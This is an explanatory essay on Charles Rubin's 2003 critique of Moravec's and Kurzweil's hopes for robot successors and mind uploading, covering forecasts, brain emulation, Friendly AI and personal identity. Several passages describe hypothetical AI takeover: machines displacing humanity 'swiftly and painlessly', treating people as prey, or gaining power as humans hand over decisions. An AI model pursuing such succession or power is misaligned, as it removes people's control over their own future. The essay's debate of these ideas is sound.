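# Charles Rubin's 2003 case against Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil on robot successors

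## The robot future that Moravec and Kurzweil predicted and welcomed

In spring 2003 the American political scientist Charles T. Rubin published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* in the first issue of The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. The article argues against a small group of scientists and engineers who expected intelligent machines to replace human beings as the leading form of life, and who welcomed this. Rubin's chief targets were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He called the group "extinctionists", a hostile name they do not use for themselves. He asked whether the arrival of such machines would be good, whether people had to accept it, and whether anyone would survive to enjoy it, but he left open whether the machines could exist.

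Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon University, where he helped set up the Robotics Institute in 1980. He knew how hard robots are to build. He told Charles Platt, for the 1995 Wired profile *Superhumanism*, that he had spent most of the 1970s trying to get a robot across a room. By 1979 the robot made it across three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet. Moravec set out his expectations in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Kurzweil had made his name with software that recognises printed characters and with the first machines that read text aloud to blind people. His book on the subject was *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

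Both men are established figures in transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In *The Transhumanist Reader*, More and Vita-More (2013) describe it as a class of philosophies that seek to continue human evolution "beyond its current human form", and they include pieces by Moravec and Kurzweil. Rubin thought Moravec's *Mind Children* was perhaps the movement's founding text.

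### The forecast

Both forecasts begin with the claim that evolution speeds up. In *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) reasoned that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies more powerful methods for the next. The main animal body plans took tens of millions of years, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, the first steps of technology tens of thousands, and the World Wide Web only a few years. Moravec went further, arguing that culture already carries information between generations outside the genes, and that it will no longer need people once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Then, he wrote in *Mind Children*, "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

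The next premise is that the brain is a machine whose work a computer could do. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) estimated the computing power this would take, starting from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the nervous system. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying about ten results a second, and a computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, which makes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at 10 trillion (10¹³) instructions a second. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, or doubling in power for the same price about every two years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain around 2010 and a personal computer around 2030. The factor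 of 10,000 is plainly a guess, but a tenfold error would move these dates by less than seven years.

For the robots themselves Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, laid out four generations, each lasting a decade.

| Generation | Dates | Million instructions per second | Comparable animal | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General-purpose perception, handling and movement |
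| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from reward and punishment |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

Kurzweil's schedule was similar. He expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain by 2020, the software to follow around 2030, and nonbiological intelligence to dominate the biological kind by perhaps 2040 or 2050. His best-known prediction is that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell it from a person in a typed conversation.

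Lanier had objected that only hardware improves exponentially, while software stays brittle and unwieldy. Kurzweil replied that programmers' productivity also doubles, though only about every six years, and that engineers can copy a working design, the brain. He thought they would have detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years. He added that the design must be fairly compact, because the human genome, stripped of repetition, holds only about 23 million bytes. A compact design would make it somewhat easier to build a brainlike machine and let it learn, but would help much less with copying a particular adult, because Kurzweil himself estimated that a description of one brain's connections would take a million times the information in the genome.

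Moravec and Kurzweil differed on what would happen after machines caught up with human beings. Moravec expected that people would first lose their jobs. In his 1994 account, voters tax the robot-run companies to pay everyone a pension, lowering the retirement age "towards birth", and keep the companies obedient by building laws into the machines' motives. Anyone who wants to grow beyond broad human limits must give up legal standing as a human being, take a severance payment and leave Earth. In space these "Exes", a mixture of former humans and orphaned company divisions, redesign themselves, compete, and absorb neighbours who fail to keep up. Moravec told Platt that the machines would eventually want Earth too, and that he did not think "humanity will last long under these conditions". The takeover would be "swift and painless". Afterwards the machines might re-create the human past in simulation,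 out of interest in their own origins.

Kurzweil counted technology as part of a "human-machine civilization" rather than as a rival to humanity, and Rubin quotes his line "we will be software". Kurzweil expected people to merge gradually with their machines, and the dominant intelligence to derive from human intelligence. His view differed from Moravec's, but not completely. Moravec granted that one could describe the outcome as humanity producing a successor or transforming itself, and he had an elaborate plan for people who did not want to stay behind.

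### Moving a mind into a machine

The plan was mind uploading, which means scanning a brain and running its functions on a computer, where the person is supposed to continue. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, described the operation from the patient's side. You lie awake with your skull numbed while a robot surgeon opens it and selects a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface. The surgeon scans the clump's structure and chemistry without damaging it, writes a program that models its behaviour, and runs the program on a computer beside you. Fine wires give the program the same inputs as the neurons, so you and the surgeon can compare the two. Tiny relays then let you replace the clump with the program by pressing a button, and you switch back and forth. If you notice no difference, the surgeon makes the new connection permanent, removes the clump and moves to the next.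 For a brain of 86 billion neurons, that means some 860 million rounds. At the end the skull is empty, you have not lost your train of thought, and the surgeon installs the computer in a new body of your choice.

The procedure is appealing because it happens in small steps, none of which looks like the moment of death. Moravec also offered other routes. A machine could scan the whole brain at once and build a duplicate. A portable computer could accompany you through life, learn to imitate you, and take over when you die. Or surgeons could cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, and connect a computer to both ends. The computer would learn the signals that pass between the halves and take over the brain's functions as the tissue failed. All of these rest on what he called pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process in the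 brain and body, not the matter that carries them.

Moravec expected an uploaded mind not only to live longer but also to think a thousand times faster, keep backup copies, travel by laser beam, and run in several bodies at once and later merge the memories. It could also take in memories from other people, and even from whales and elephants. He conceded that in the long run most of the experiences in each mind would have come from someone else, and individuals would give way to "larger, communal egos".

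Such a mind would not need a human shape either. Moravec's favourite alternative was the bush robot, a stem that branches into smaller arms, and then still smaller ones, down to fingers too small to see. In *Robot Bushes* the stem is a metre long and a few centimetres thick. After 30 levels of branching it ends in about a billion fingers, each a thousandth of a millimetre long and able to move a million times a second. After 50 levels there are 10¹⁵ fingers, each a nanometre long. These totals match a bush in which every branch forks in two (2³⁰ is about a billion). Such a machine could handle matter almost molecule by molecule and break up into a cloud of tiny fliers. Moravec wrote under a drawing of one in *Robot* that "magic is routine" for it.

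### Why they thought it good

Much of Moravec's moral case is a complaint about the human body and its short life. People live just long enough to start working things out, he told Platt, before the brain deteriorates and they die. He also considered death a waste. Genes usually survive in children and relatives, but, he wrote in *Mind Children*, "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". Rubin also quotes him as resenting "very insistent drives" that take enormous effort to satisfy and are "never completely appeased". Uploading was meant to solve all these problems. A mind with backups would have little to fear from disease or accident, and a mind that could read and edit its own program would not have to put up with the drives that evolution gave it.

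Moravec also had a reason unrelated to any dislike of the human body. He told Platt that humanity will sooner or later face something it cannot survive, such as an ice age, an incurable disease, a comet or an unstable sun. Descendants who can live anywhere might survive it. He doubted that people could escape these dangers by settling space in human bodies. Protein is stable only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure and is very sensitive to radiation, so even genetically improved humans would be poorly equipped to live away from Earth.

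When people took this as a plan for human extinction, Moravec replied that the robots would be our children. He told Platt that they would be "a continuation of us" and no more the end of humanity than any new generation is the end of its parents. They would start from human knowledge and programming, and he thought they would keep many of our values. Uploading was for people who did not want to be outlived. He disliked the prospect of spending a long life "staring stupidly" at machines while they explained their discoveries in baby talk.

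The largest good Moravec pictured was a civilisation that combines all the life of the solar system and spreads outward, "converting non-life into mind", until perhaps the whole universe thinks. Kurzweil expressed a similar hope in religious language. He argued in his reply to Lanier that evolution moves towards greater intelligence, creativity, beauty and love, and that since people have described God as having those qualities without limit, evolution moves in "a spiritual direction". But he was more guarded than Moravec, and called the change good only "on balance", since technology might relieve poverty and suffering but had always amplified destruction as well.

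### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

Kurzweil's Turing test date has held up well. In a study released in 2025 and since published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran the three-party test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator chats by text with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes must decide which is the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students and the rest recruited online. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they picked the people it faced. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot,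 23% of the time and the older model GPT-4o 21%.

The two successful models had instructions to play a particular human character. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. Bergen concludes that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, since the models won partly by making mistakes as a person would. That fairly limits what the result proves about minds, but Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was, if anything, too cautious. In 2001 he had refused to count contests on restricted topics as real Turing tests, and Jones and Bergen did not restrict topics.

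Machine ability has advanced fast, mainly because developers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data, an approach that neither man had stressed and that did not require copying a brain. Kurzweil deserves part of the credit, because he said that reverse engineering the brain was not the only way, and his own field used self-organising networks. Moravec had written in *After Life* that artificial neural networks seemed best at the kind of learning that slugs do, and he favoured robots that would begin with seeing and moving and develop from there. His first generation, a general-purpose machine that households would buy with a cleaning program, did not arrive in the decade he predicted. Kurzweil was also wrong in places. Rubin cites his expectation that by 2019 people would prefer virtual sex, with complete sensory feedback, to the ordinary kind. The most important dates, Moravec's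 2040 and Kurzweil's 2040 to 2050, are still ahead, and recent progress makes them look less extravagant than they did in 2003.

Uploading has progressed far more slowly. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent survey in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They reserve "emulation" for a model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal causes, and call a model that only matches the outputs a "simulation". Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which will probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary leaves out. By this definition, Moravec's portable mimic would be a simulation even if it convinced the family.

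Emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring and a record of its activity, and researchers have little of either for humans. The largest piece of human brain they have mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. They had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, but at that price a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Recording activity is even harder, and no one has captured the individual signals of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to prevent such recordings of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future.

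Moravec's surgeon would have to read the structure, chemistry and behaviour of living tissue in a conscious patient, which no one can yet do. Anatomists today map synapses by fixing a dead brain in chemicals and cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and they cannot yet work out from the wiring alone what the neurons do. Faster computers have not solved the problem either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified simulation of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly ten times what Moravec allowed for a human being. A single advanced chip can calculate that fast, but it lacks the memory to hold the model. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's job with efficient programs, and copying a brain neuron by neuron takes much more.

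Brain emulation has so far reached the fruit fly. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its own connections. A person uploaded with the same limitation could not form new memories either. In September Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced the largest brain map so far, which covers a male fly's nervous system and includes over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about half a million times as many, and they say that modelling it "remains out of reach".

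Researchers no longer treat emulating a human brain as fantasy. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) estimates that full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish are three to eight years away, and that a human brain emulation is a few decades away and would need about an entire data centre. Stanford has begun a nearer-term project, a "digital twin" of the human brain trained on data that scientists plan to collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. Such a model, fitted to recordings, might predict a good deal about how brains respond without transferring any particular person into a machine.

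## Rubin's argument that humans need not give way to machines

Rubin taught political science at Duquesne University in Pittsburgh, the city where Moravec built his robots. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, published The New Atlantis in its early years, as the journal's editors mention in *Science, Technology, and The Public Interest*. Much of the journal's first issue (2003) dealt with biotechnology. Leon Kass, then chairman of the President's Council on Bioethics, wrote about the pursuit of perfection, and Gilbert Meilaender wrote about mortality and the generations. Rubin's thirteen-page essay in that issue extended the worry about biotechnology to machines, which he thought were a more dramatic case than genetic engineering.

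Rubin thought nearly every step in the forecast was open to doubt, from the future of computer chips to the nature of consciousness, but he didn't rest his case on those doubts. He argued in The New Atlantis that nobody knows the limits of human ingenuity, so a critic who relies on a technical obstacle may be proved wrong. He therefore judged the goal instead. There is little point in judging a goal if people have no choice about pursuing it, so he had to show that they could refuse or set limits, though not that doing so would be easy or likely. The strategy has held up well, because anyone who predicted in 2003 that no machine would pass for a person in conversation was wrong. Rubin (2018) later wrote that deep learning had made a humanlike artificial mind more plausible, and that trying to build one might be no "fool's errand".

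Rubin thought the wish to be replaced by machines began in resentment of the body itself, not just its diseases. Even a healthy eye looks poorly engineered to someone who thinks this way, because its wiring obstructs its vision and it detects only a narrow band of the spectrum. Francis Bacon and René Descartes, the founders of modern science, had already taught people to treat nature as a tool for improving their condition. But Bacon sought "the relief of man's estate", not the abolition of man. Rubin thought that faith in evolution led people from the first aim to the second. The extinctionists believe that chance alone produced human beings, but also that evolution is about to acquire a purpose through them, and people who believe this can feel more loyalty to an imagined future than to anyone now alive. This may be a shrewd account of motives, but it does not show that the goal is bad,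 since a person can resent the body and still be right that a better one is possible.

### Whether "extinctionist" is a fair label

Moravec had rejected the description eight years before Rubin used it. When Platt suggested that the machines would bring about humanity's demise, Moravec answered, "I don't consider it a demise". He called the robots a continuation of us but also doubted that humanity would last long. Those views are consistent only if "us" covers more than the biological species, as he intended. In *Mind Children* he wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which means that people are displaced by their own descendants. The most damaging phrase in the profile, that all this is "the best thing we could hope for", is Platt's paraphrase, although it is sometimes quoted as Moravec's own words.

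The label is therefore accurate about what Moravec expected to happen to biological humans, and in implying that he was cheerful about it. It is unfair if it suggests that he wanted people dead. Rubin also used "extinction" broadly, to cover any combination of people turning themselves into machines and people losing out to machines, so a world in which everybody uploaded willingly would qualify. Moravec would say that nobody had died in that world. Calling it extinction assumes that uploading does not preserve the person, which is one of the points in dispute.

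The word fits Kurzweil less well, because he expected humans to merge with machines. But Rubin pointed to a harder line in Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where those who choose enhancement inherit the Earth because those who refuse it die off. Rubin made this point in a chapter written for the President's Council and republished by The New Atlantis (2008).

### The argument from evolution

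Moravec told Platt that progress is "inflicted on people", as natural evolution is, and that people like himself have about as much influence on it as mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. Rubin took such claims as an argument that humans must give way to machines. The argument is that evolution has produced a species clever enough to direct evolution, and that this species will use the ability, just as creatures with eyes do not walk around blindfolded. The machines it makes will be more intelligent than their makers and will supersede them, as humans superseded other species.

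Rubin replied that evolutionary theory explains why some organisms survive and others do not, but gives no one an "obligation to commit suicide". He accepted that humanity will end some day, through changes in biology or astronomy if nothing else, but thought this was no reason to hasten the end, just as a person's mortality is no reason to hasten death. He also argued that intelligence is one human quality among many, and that the extinctionists had given no reason to maximise it at the expense of the rest. These arguments seem right, and they rule out evolution as a source of duties.

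Rubin also used the evolutionary argument against its proponents. If the power to direct evolution destroys the species that has it, he argued, then it does not benefit that species, which has no reason to develop it that far. This is a good reason to stop, but it is not evidence that people will. Natural selection has no foresight, and it can favour a trait that helps individuals but drives the whole population to extinction. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide.

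Moravec could have replied better by drawing on what he told Platt, that evolution is "the selection and growth of information", passed from one generation to the next. On that view, robots that start from human knowledge are human offspring, and the ability that produced them has served the people who have it much as fertility does. Rubin could answer only by denying the kinship, and he did, because he thought the break between people and such machines was so radical that no "we" would include both. His evolutionary argument therefore depends on his argument about identity.

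Rubin found his model of refusal in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler recalled in a later preface that the first part of the book he wrote was "Darwin among the Machines", an article for a Christchurch newspaper, written while he was living in New Zealand. Some reviewers took the chapters on machines for a joke at Darwin's expense, which Butler denied in another preface. In the story, a scholar writes that conscious beings have had perhaps twenty million years to develop, while machines have made most of their progress in the last thousand, and concludes that it would be safer to stop them now. His book persuades the Erewhonians to scrap every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they reach by haggling, and a civil war follows between supporters and opponents of machinery. Another Erewhonian writer objects that machines are only extra limbs carried outside the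 body, which is close to Kurzweil's view.

Rubin thinks the story shows an "obvious response" to the threat. But Erewhon is hidden behind a mountain range and has no competitors, so its people could give up their machines without considering what neighbours would do with theirs.

### Competition without consent

Because countries have rivals, people argue that if "we" do not build robot successors, "they" will. In 2003 Rubin called this argument "obviously thin" and spent almost no time on it, though he admitted that commercial, military, medical and intellectual incentives would drive much of the research. The argument deserves more attention. Suppose that two states would both prefer a world without robot successors. Each still gains by having more capable machines, whatever the other does, and each would suffer badly if only the other had them. Both therefore build them and end up with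 a result that neither wanted, even if nobody welcomes extinction or believes that evolution demands it.

People could give way to machines through a series of voluntary purchases, without ever deciding whether human beings should stay in charge. Moravec told Platt that he was only suggesting "we give people a choice". They could buy a housecleaning robot or not, then upgrade to one that learns, then to one that claims to be conscious and seems to care about them, and then to one that is also intelligent enough to explain why what they want is not what they should do. He was sure that people would want each of these. When Platt asked about people who did not love progress, Moravec replied that they would "get used to it".

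Rubin came to take this danger seriously. In his chapter for the President's Council, he warned that letting people do as they please may "pave the way to a redesigned humanity" without anyone intending it. The same device that repairs a damaged eye can improve a healthy one, so the technology has no built-in stopping point, and he thought it naive to assume that morality would provide one.

In the book chapter *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, Rubin (2008) called the arms-race argument powerful and said nobody in the real world can ignore it, but he held that it shows only that restraint is difficult, not that it is impossible or undesirable. If the argument worked, it would work against every restriction, including some that transhumanists support. Kurzweil had joined the computer scientist Bill Joy, a leading critic of such technologies, in a 2005 editorial against the decision to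 publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the movement's main FAQ, called global security transhumanism's most fundamental requirement. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have failed in places, yet few people conclude that governments should put the plans on the web and let anyone buy the materials. Rubin argued that restraint becomes more plausible as the group that agrees on it grows and as law or custom enforces the agreement.

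These points defeat the claim that replacement is inevitable. Rubin (2006), in *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, had already noted that the twentieth century was full of "historical inevitabilities that weren't". But his examples make restraint look easier than it would be with computers. Kurzweil and Joy were protesting a decision officials had already made, and they lost. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and earn nothing in ordinary trade, while a capable computer earns its owner money every day. Rubin himself judged in 2003 that the practical benefits of computers were too great for people to give them up. And if people agreed not to build robot successors, a single builder who broke the agreement might be enough to make restraint fail.

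He also thought that talk of necessity gives people an excuse. In *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (The New Atlantis, 2011), he examined Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1921. As the robots surround the factory that made them, the firm's bookkeeper, Busman, says that demand was irresistible and that it is naive to think otherwise. Nearly all his colleagues are glad to hear this because it means none of them is to blame.

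### Whether machines could be made to treat people well

Replacement might matter less if the successors were kind, and Moravec expected them to look on people as parents. Rubin asked in 2003 why robots that had outcompeted people would not be more likely to see them as "prey". He argued that human morality suits human biology, and that beings with a different nature may have no inclination to follow it. He quoted the warning in *Erewhon* against putting "much trust in the moral sense of any machine".

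Rubin's other evidence was Kurzweil's estimate that about half the computing power of the robot world would go on security, such as fighting off viruses and hostile nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules). He took this to mean a new "war of all against all". That goes too far, because strong defences can also keep the peace. Moravec told Platt that robots would seldom fight, since fighting wastes energy and a third party can eat what is left. That gives robots a reason not to attack their equals, but little reason to spare people, who could not fight back hard enough to deter them. Rubin made a similar point about Bostrom's imagined posthumans in The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008). He argued that kings and conquerors have shown mercy partly because religion bound them or because they might need mercy themselves later, and that beings with complete control of their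 world would have neither reason.

Rubin's position is not entirely consistent. He also maintained that nobody can know what such beings would want, and that love and curiosity might mean nothing to them. If so, he cannot know that they would treat people as prey. He can still argue that people have no grounds for trusting them, and that anyone who proposes to hand over the Earth to them should have very good grounds for that trust.

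Some researchers hoped to supply those grounds by designing machines to be benevolent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, proposed this in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He argued that resentment and the urge to rebel come from the tribal politics of human ancestors, so a machine would not have them merely because it was intelligent. He wanted to give the machine a good will, which he thought safer than using rules to restrain a bad one. A friendly machine would do what people asked as long as this hurt nobody else. It would cause no involuntary pain or death, and would try to prevent both. Yudkowsky left most other questions of value to individual choice and concentrated on how the machine would learn, with programmers answering its questions about real and hypothetical decisions. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2008), preferred to model the learning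 on human moral development.

In his 2011 essay, Rubin replied to these three writers. He objected that if a machine's motives are alien, we can judge it friendly only by its behaviour. Someone must then decide which behaviour is friendly, the question Yudkowsky had hoped to leave open. A machine that learns from its programmers will also pick up their confusions and disagreements. If it somehow became morally wiser than its programmers, they would be like children, unable to tell a wise decision that looks wrong from one that is wrong. Rubin had stated this as a law in 2003: "any sufficiently advanced benevolence may be indistinguishable from malevolence."

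Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman mostly extended Rubin's case in a response in The New Atlantis, *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine a child asking a robot babysitter for ice cream. Yudkowsky's definition seems to allow it, but the robot also knows the risks of eating fat and sugar and of eating too little fat, and the child may be very sad. In a harder case, an armed robot sees one person about to shoot another and can prevent it only by shooting first. Keiper and Schulman argue that more computing power will not settle such cases, because people disagree about how to weigh the outcomes, and that one would have to solve ethics before one could guarantee good behaviour. They conclude that a being without longings much like ours "cannot be our friend".

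The demand for a guarantee is too strict, since human babysitters haven't solved ethics either. Even without a finished moral theory, today's language models handle the ice cream case about as sensibly as a decent babysitter would, because they have learned from an enormous record of how people talk about such situations. But Rubin anticipated the question of whether "no more unreliable a friend than a human being" is good enough when the friend is far more powerful than any person. Yudkowsky himself has lost confidence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine safe, and they call for an international halt.

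Rubin worried that the better such machines work, the more people will depend on them, until their owners control them in name only. Humans would then have given way without violence or mind uploading, by handing over one difficult decision after another.

### What Rubin would have people do

In 2003 Rubin thought restricting computers was unpromising, though he cited Butler's suggestion that the time to act may be before the machines show what they can do. He thought the benefits were too great and the danger too remote, and since computers already did many things better than people, he saw "no natural place to enforce a stopping point". Instead, he wanted people to better understand human life, including the virtues he thought inseparable from its limits, so that they would be slower to accept a machine as their equal or better. He also wanted a wider idea of progress, and asked whether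 a Chinese peasant would want this future or whether the "we" in these forecasts included only people like the forecasters.

That remedy addresses what people want, and it might well persuade some of them not to upload themselves or not to admire their successors. It does much less to address competition, because a country of thoughtful readers would still have rivals. Rubin's later writing partly fills this gap. By 2008 he was defending laws and customs as well as better ideas, and he argued that rules should not be dropped just because some people break them, just as murders are no reason to drop the laws against murder.

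In 2026, people with some power to act proposed the kind of stopping point that Rubin had not found. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI that laboratories agree on how far machines may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent systems altogether, but it has not become law. Rubin's problem of where to draw the line remains. OpenAI suggests measuring models by how well they predict text, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival laboratory, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy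 to game. Still, an arbitrary line can be useful, as speed limits show, so Rubin probably gave up on limits too early.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a machine by reward), is among the defenders of succession. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. The first premise is the old argument from competition. Rubin's answer, that people who have no common authority today may yet agree on rules, still applies. Sutton thought people could choose to regard the machines as offspring and be proud of them. Patel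 replied that someone in Russia before the revolution might have agreed that things had to change and still have wanted to know what the change would be. Rubin had made a similar complaint in 2008, that transhumanists promise change and call it progress without naming a goal by which anyone could tell the two apart.

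## Whether an uploaded mind would still be the same person

Uploading can offer immortality only if the uploaded mind is the same person as the original. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, separates three questions: whether engineers can reproduce the functions of a nervous system, whether the result would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. Rubin's dispute with Moravec was over the third question.

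### Moravec's argument for pattern identity

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec began with the objection that a machine's copy of a mind could be perfect and still be "a self-deluded imposter". On this view, if the copying destroyed the original, that person would be dead, even if the copy enjoyed itself. Moravec called this position body identity, the view that a person is the matter of a particular body and lasts only as long as that matter does. He contrasted it with his own view, pattern identity.

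Moravec's argument that an uploaded mind would be the same person starts from the fact that the matter in a body changes over a lifetime, because people eat and excrete, old cells die, and the surviving cells rebuild their parts. Since the person persists all the same, the argument goes, the person must be whatever stays when the matter goes. Moravec thought this was the pattern, and he called the rest "mere jelly."

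The first step is nearly true. Kurzweil, who argues in the same way, says that neurons survive but replace their molecules within a month. He exaggerates, since most neurons in the cortex keep their DNA for life, but few people would say their survival depends on those molecules. Hardly anyone doubts the second step. The third doesn't follow, because a person who can survive losing any particular atom, given time, may still not survive losing all living tissue. Perhaps a person is an organism that continues to exist while its material changes. The chapter *Personal Identity Theory* includes a biological account of this kind among four main approaches. On such an account, a person survives the gradual replacement of their material but not uploading.

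The pattern changes too. The Anarchist Library's *Pattern Identity*, a critique of Moravec, points out that someone who loses a thousand neurons to drug use has a different pattern of neurons but is obviously the same person. People must therefore persist through some continuity between one state and the next, not through an exact pattern. Moravec allowed for this by speaking of a process as well as a pattern. But he also thought that a recent backup tape would save most of a person, and a mind stored on tape has no process.

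Moravec tested his view on an imaginary matter transmitter. It records a traveller's atoms one at a time, knocking each out of place, and a receiver builds a duplicate from local atoms. Someone who thinks identity depends on the body must regard this as an elaborate way to kill people. Moravec held that the traveller's pattern moves down the beam and is never destroyed. If two receivers pick up the signal, two people step out, and he insisted that both are the original traveller. He compared a person to the sentence "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books it is printed in.

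The comparison with a book is the weakest part of Moravec's case. Burning one copy of a book does not damage its message, but if someone sticks a pin into one of the two travellers, only that one feels it. Moravec agreed that they would become different people as their experiences diverged. He thought that killing one of them at once would be no loss, while killing one after a year would be murder. But they would begin to diverge as soon as they opened their eyes in different rooms, so in practice there would always be two people, each of whom would lose something by being killed.

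### One patient, copied or replaced

Suppose that Ann goes to a clinic that offers two procedures. In the first, a machine scans her brain while she sleeps and starts a program with all her memories. Ann wakes unharmed, and the program wakes too, convinced that it is Ann. In the second, surgeons replace one per cent of her brain each month with electronic parts that do the same work. She goes home after each operation. After a hundred months she has no brain tissue left.

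Kurzweil had seen the difficulty with the scan before Rubin wrote. In an essay printed in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he conceded that a copy of him would not be him, since he might still be there and might not even know the copy existed. If someone then destroyed the original, that would be "the end of me". He published the same puzzle on his own site in *Who am I + What am I* (2023), where he remarks that he "may beg to differ" if he hears one morning that he now has a more durable body and that nobody needs the old one.

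Kurzweil also noticed that gradual replacement has the same result as a scan that destroys the original. Both leave a machine with Ann's pattern and no biological Ann. If the scanned copy isn't Ann, it is hard to see why the machine left by gradual replacement should be, and in 2002 he concluded that gradual replacement would also mean the end of him. Yet the body replaces its own material all the time, which seemed to imply that he was continually ending anyway. He left the puzzle unresolved, and when he returned to it in 2005, he said he still regarded himself as a pattern that persists in time despite it.

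By 2012, Kurzweil was more confident. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, Kurzweil (2012) still held that the scanned copy is someone else, but he said of gradual replacement, "You still exist." He admitted that the two resulting machines would be equivalent. He treated them differently because he saw artificial parts as one more example of the turnover that people already survive.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought such puzzles arise because people expect a deeper answer than there is. Weir illustrates this by asking whether England was the same nation before and after 1066. Someone who knew everything about the people, the territory and the laws would have nothing further to discover. Parfit thought the same was true of persons, and that their survival consists in links of memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. The rival view is that identity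 is a further, all-or-nothing fact. That view seems to require something like an indivisible soul, which Parfit did not believe in.

| View | The scan, with Ann unharmed | The replacement, 1% at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Body identity | The woman is Ann and the program is someone else | Ann is gone by the end, though no single operation seems to kill her |
| Moravec's pattern identity | Both are Ann at first, then they become two people | Ann survives |
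| Kurzweil in 2012 | The woman is Ann and the program is someone else | Ann survives |
| Identity as a further fact | At most one is Ann, presumably the woman | Ann survives or she doesn't, and no test could tell |
| Parfit | The program has much of what matters in survival, whichever one people call Ann | What matters lasts as far as Ann's psychology does |

Many people feel that slow replacement is safer. The philosopher David Chalmers, who discusses both routes in *Mind Uploading* (2014), told the science writer Carl Zimmer that gradual uploading while conscious is "the way to go" (*Brain Cuttings*, 2011). But a series of small steps could still end in the loss of the person, just as removing single grains eventually leaves no heap of sand, even though no one removal destroys it. Ann's own testimony would not show whether she had survived. According to a later critique of Moravec in The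 New Atlantis, neurons die by the thousand every day without anyone noticing. And if the new parts send the same signals as the old ones, Ann will say that she feels fine whatever has happened to her. Kurzweil's comparison with natural turnover shows that a person can survive some kinds of gradual replacement, but not that electronic replacement is one of them.

### Rubin's three objections

Rubin did not work through these cases in 2003. His objections concern what the machine would be like, so they apply whichever procedure produced it.

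Rubin began by denying that the body is a trivial part of the person. In The New Atlantis he wrote that the "I" of 16 is not the same "I" that exists at 45. Aging alters what people long for, how they understand the world and what they owe to others, and Rubin thought that none of this could be separated from having a body. A mind that had left its body would presumably change much more.

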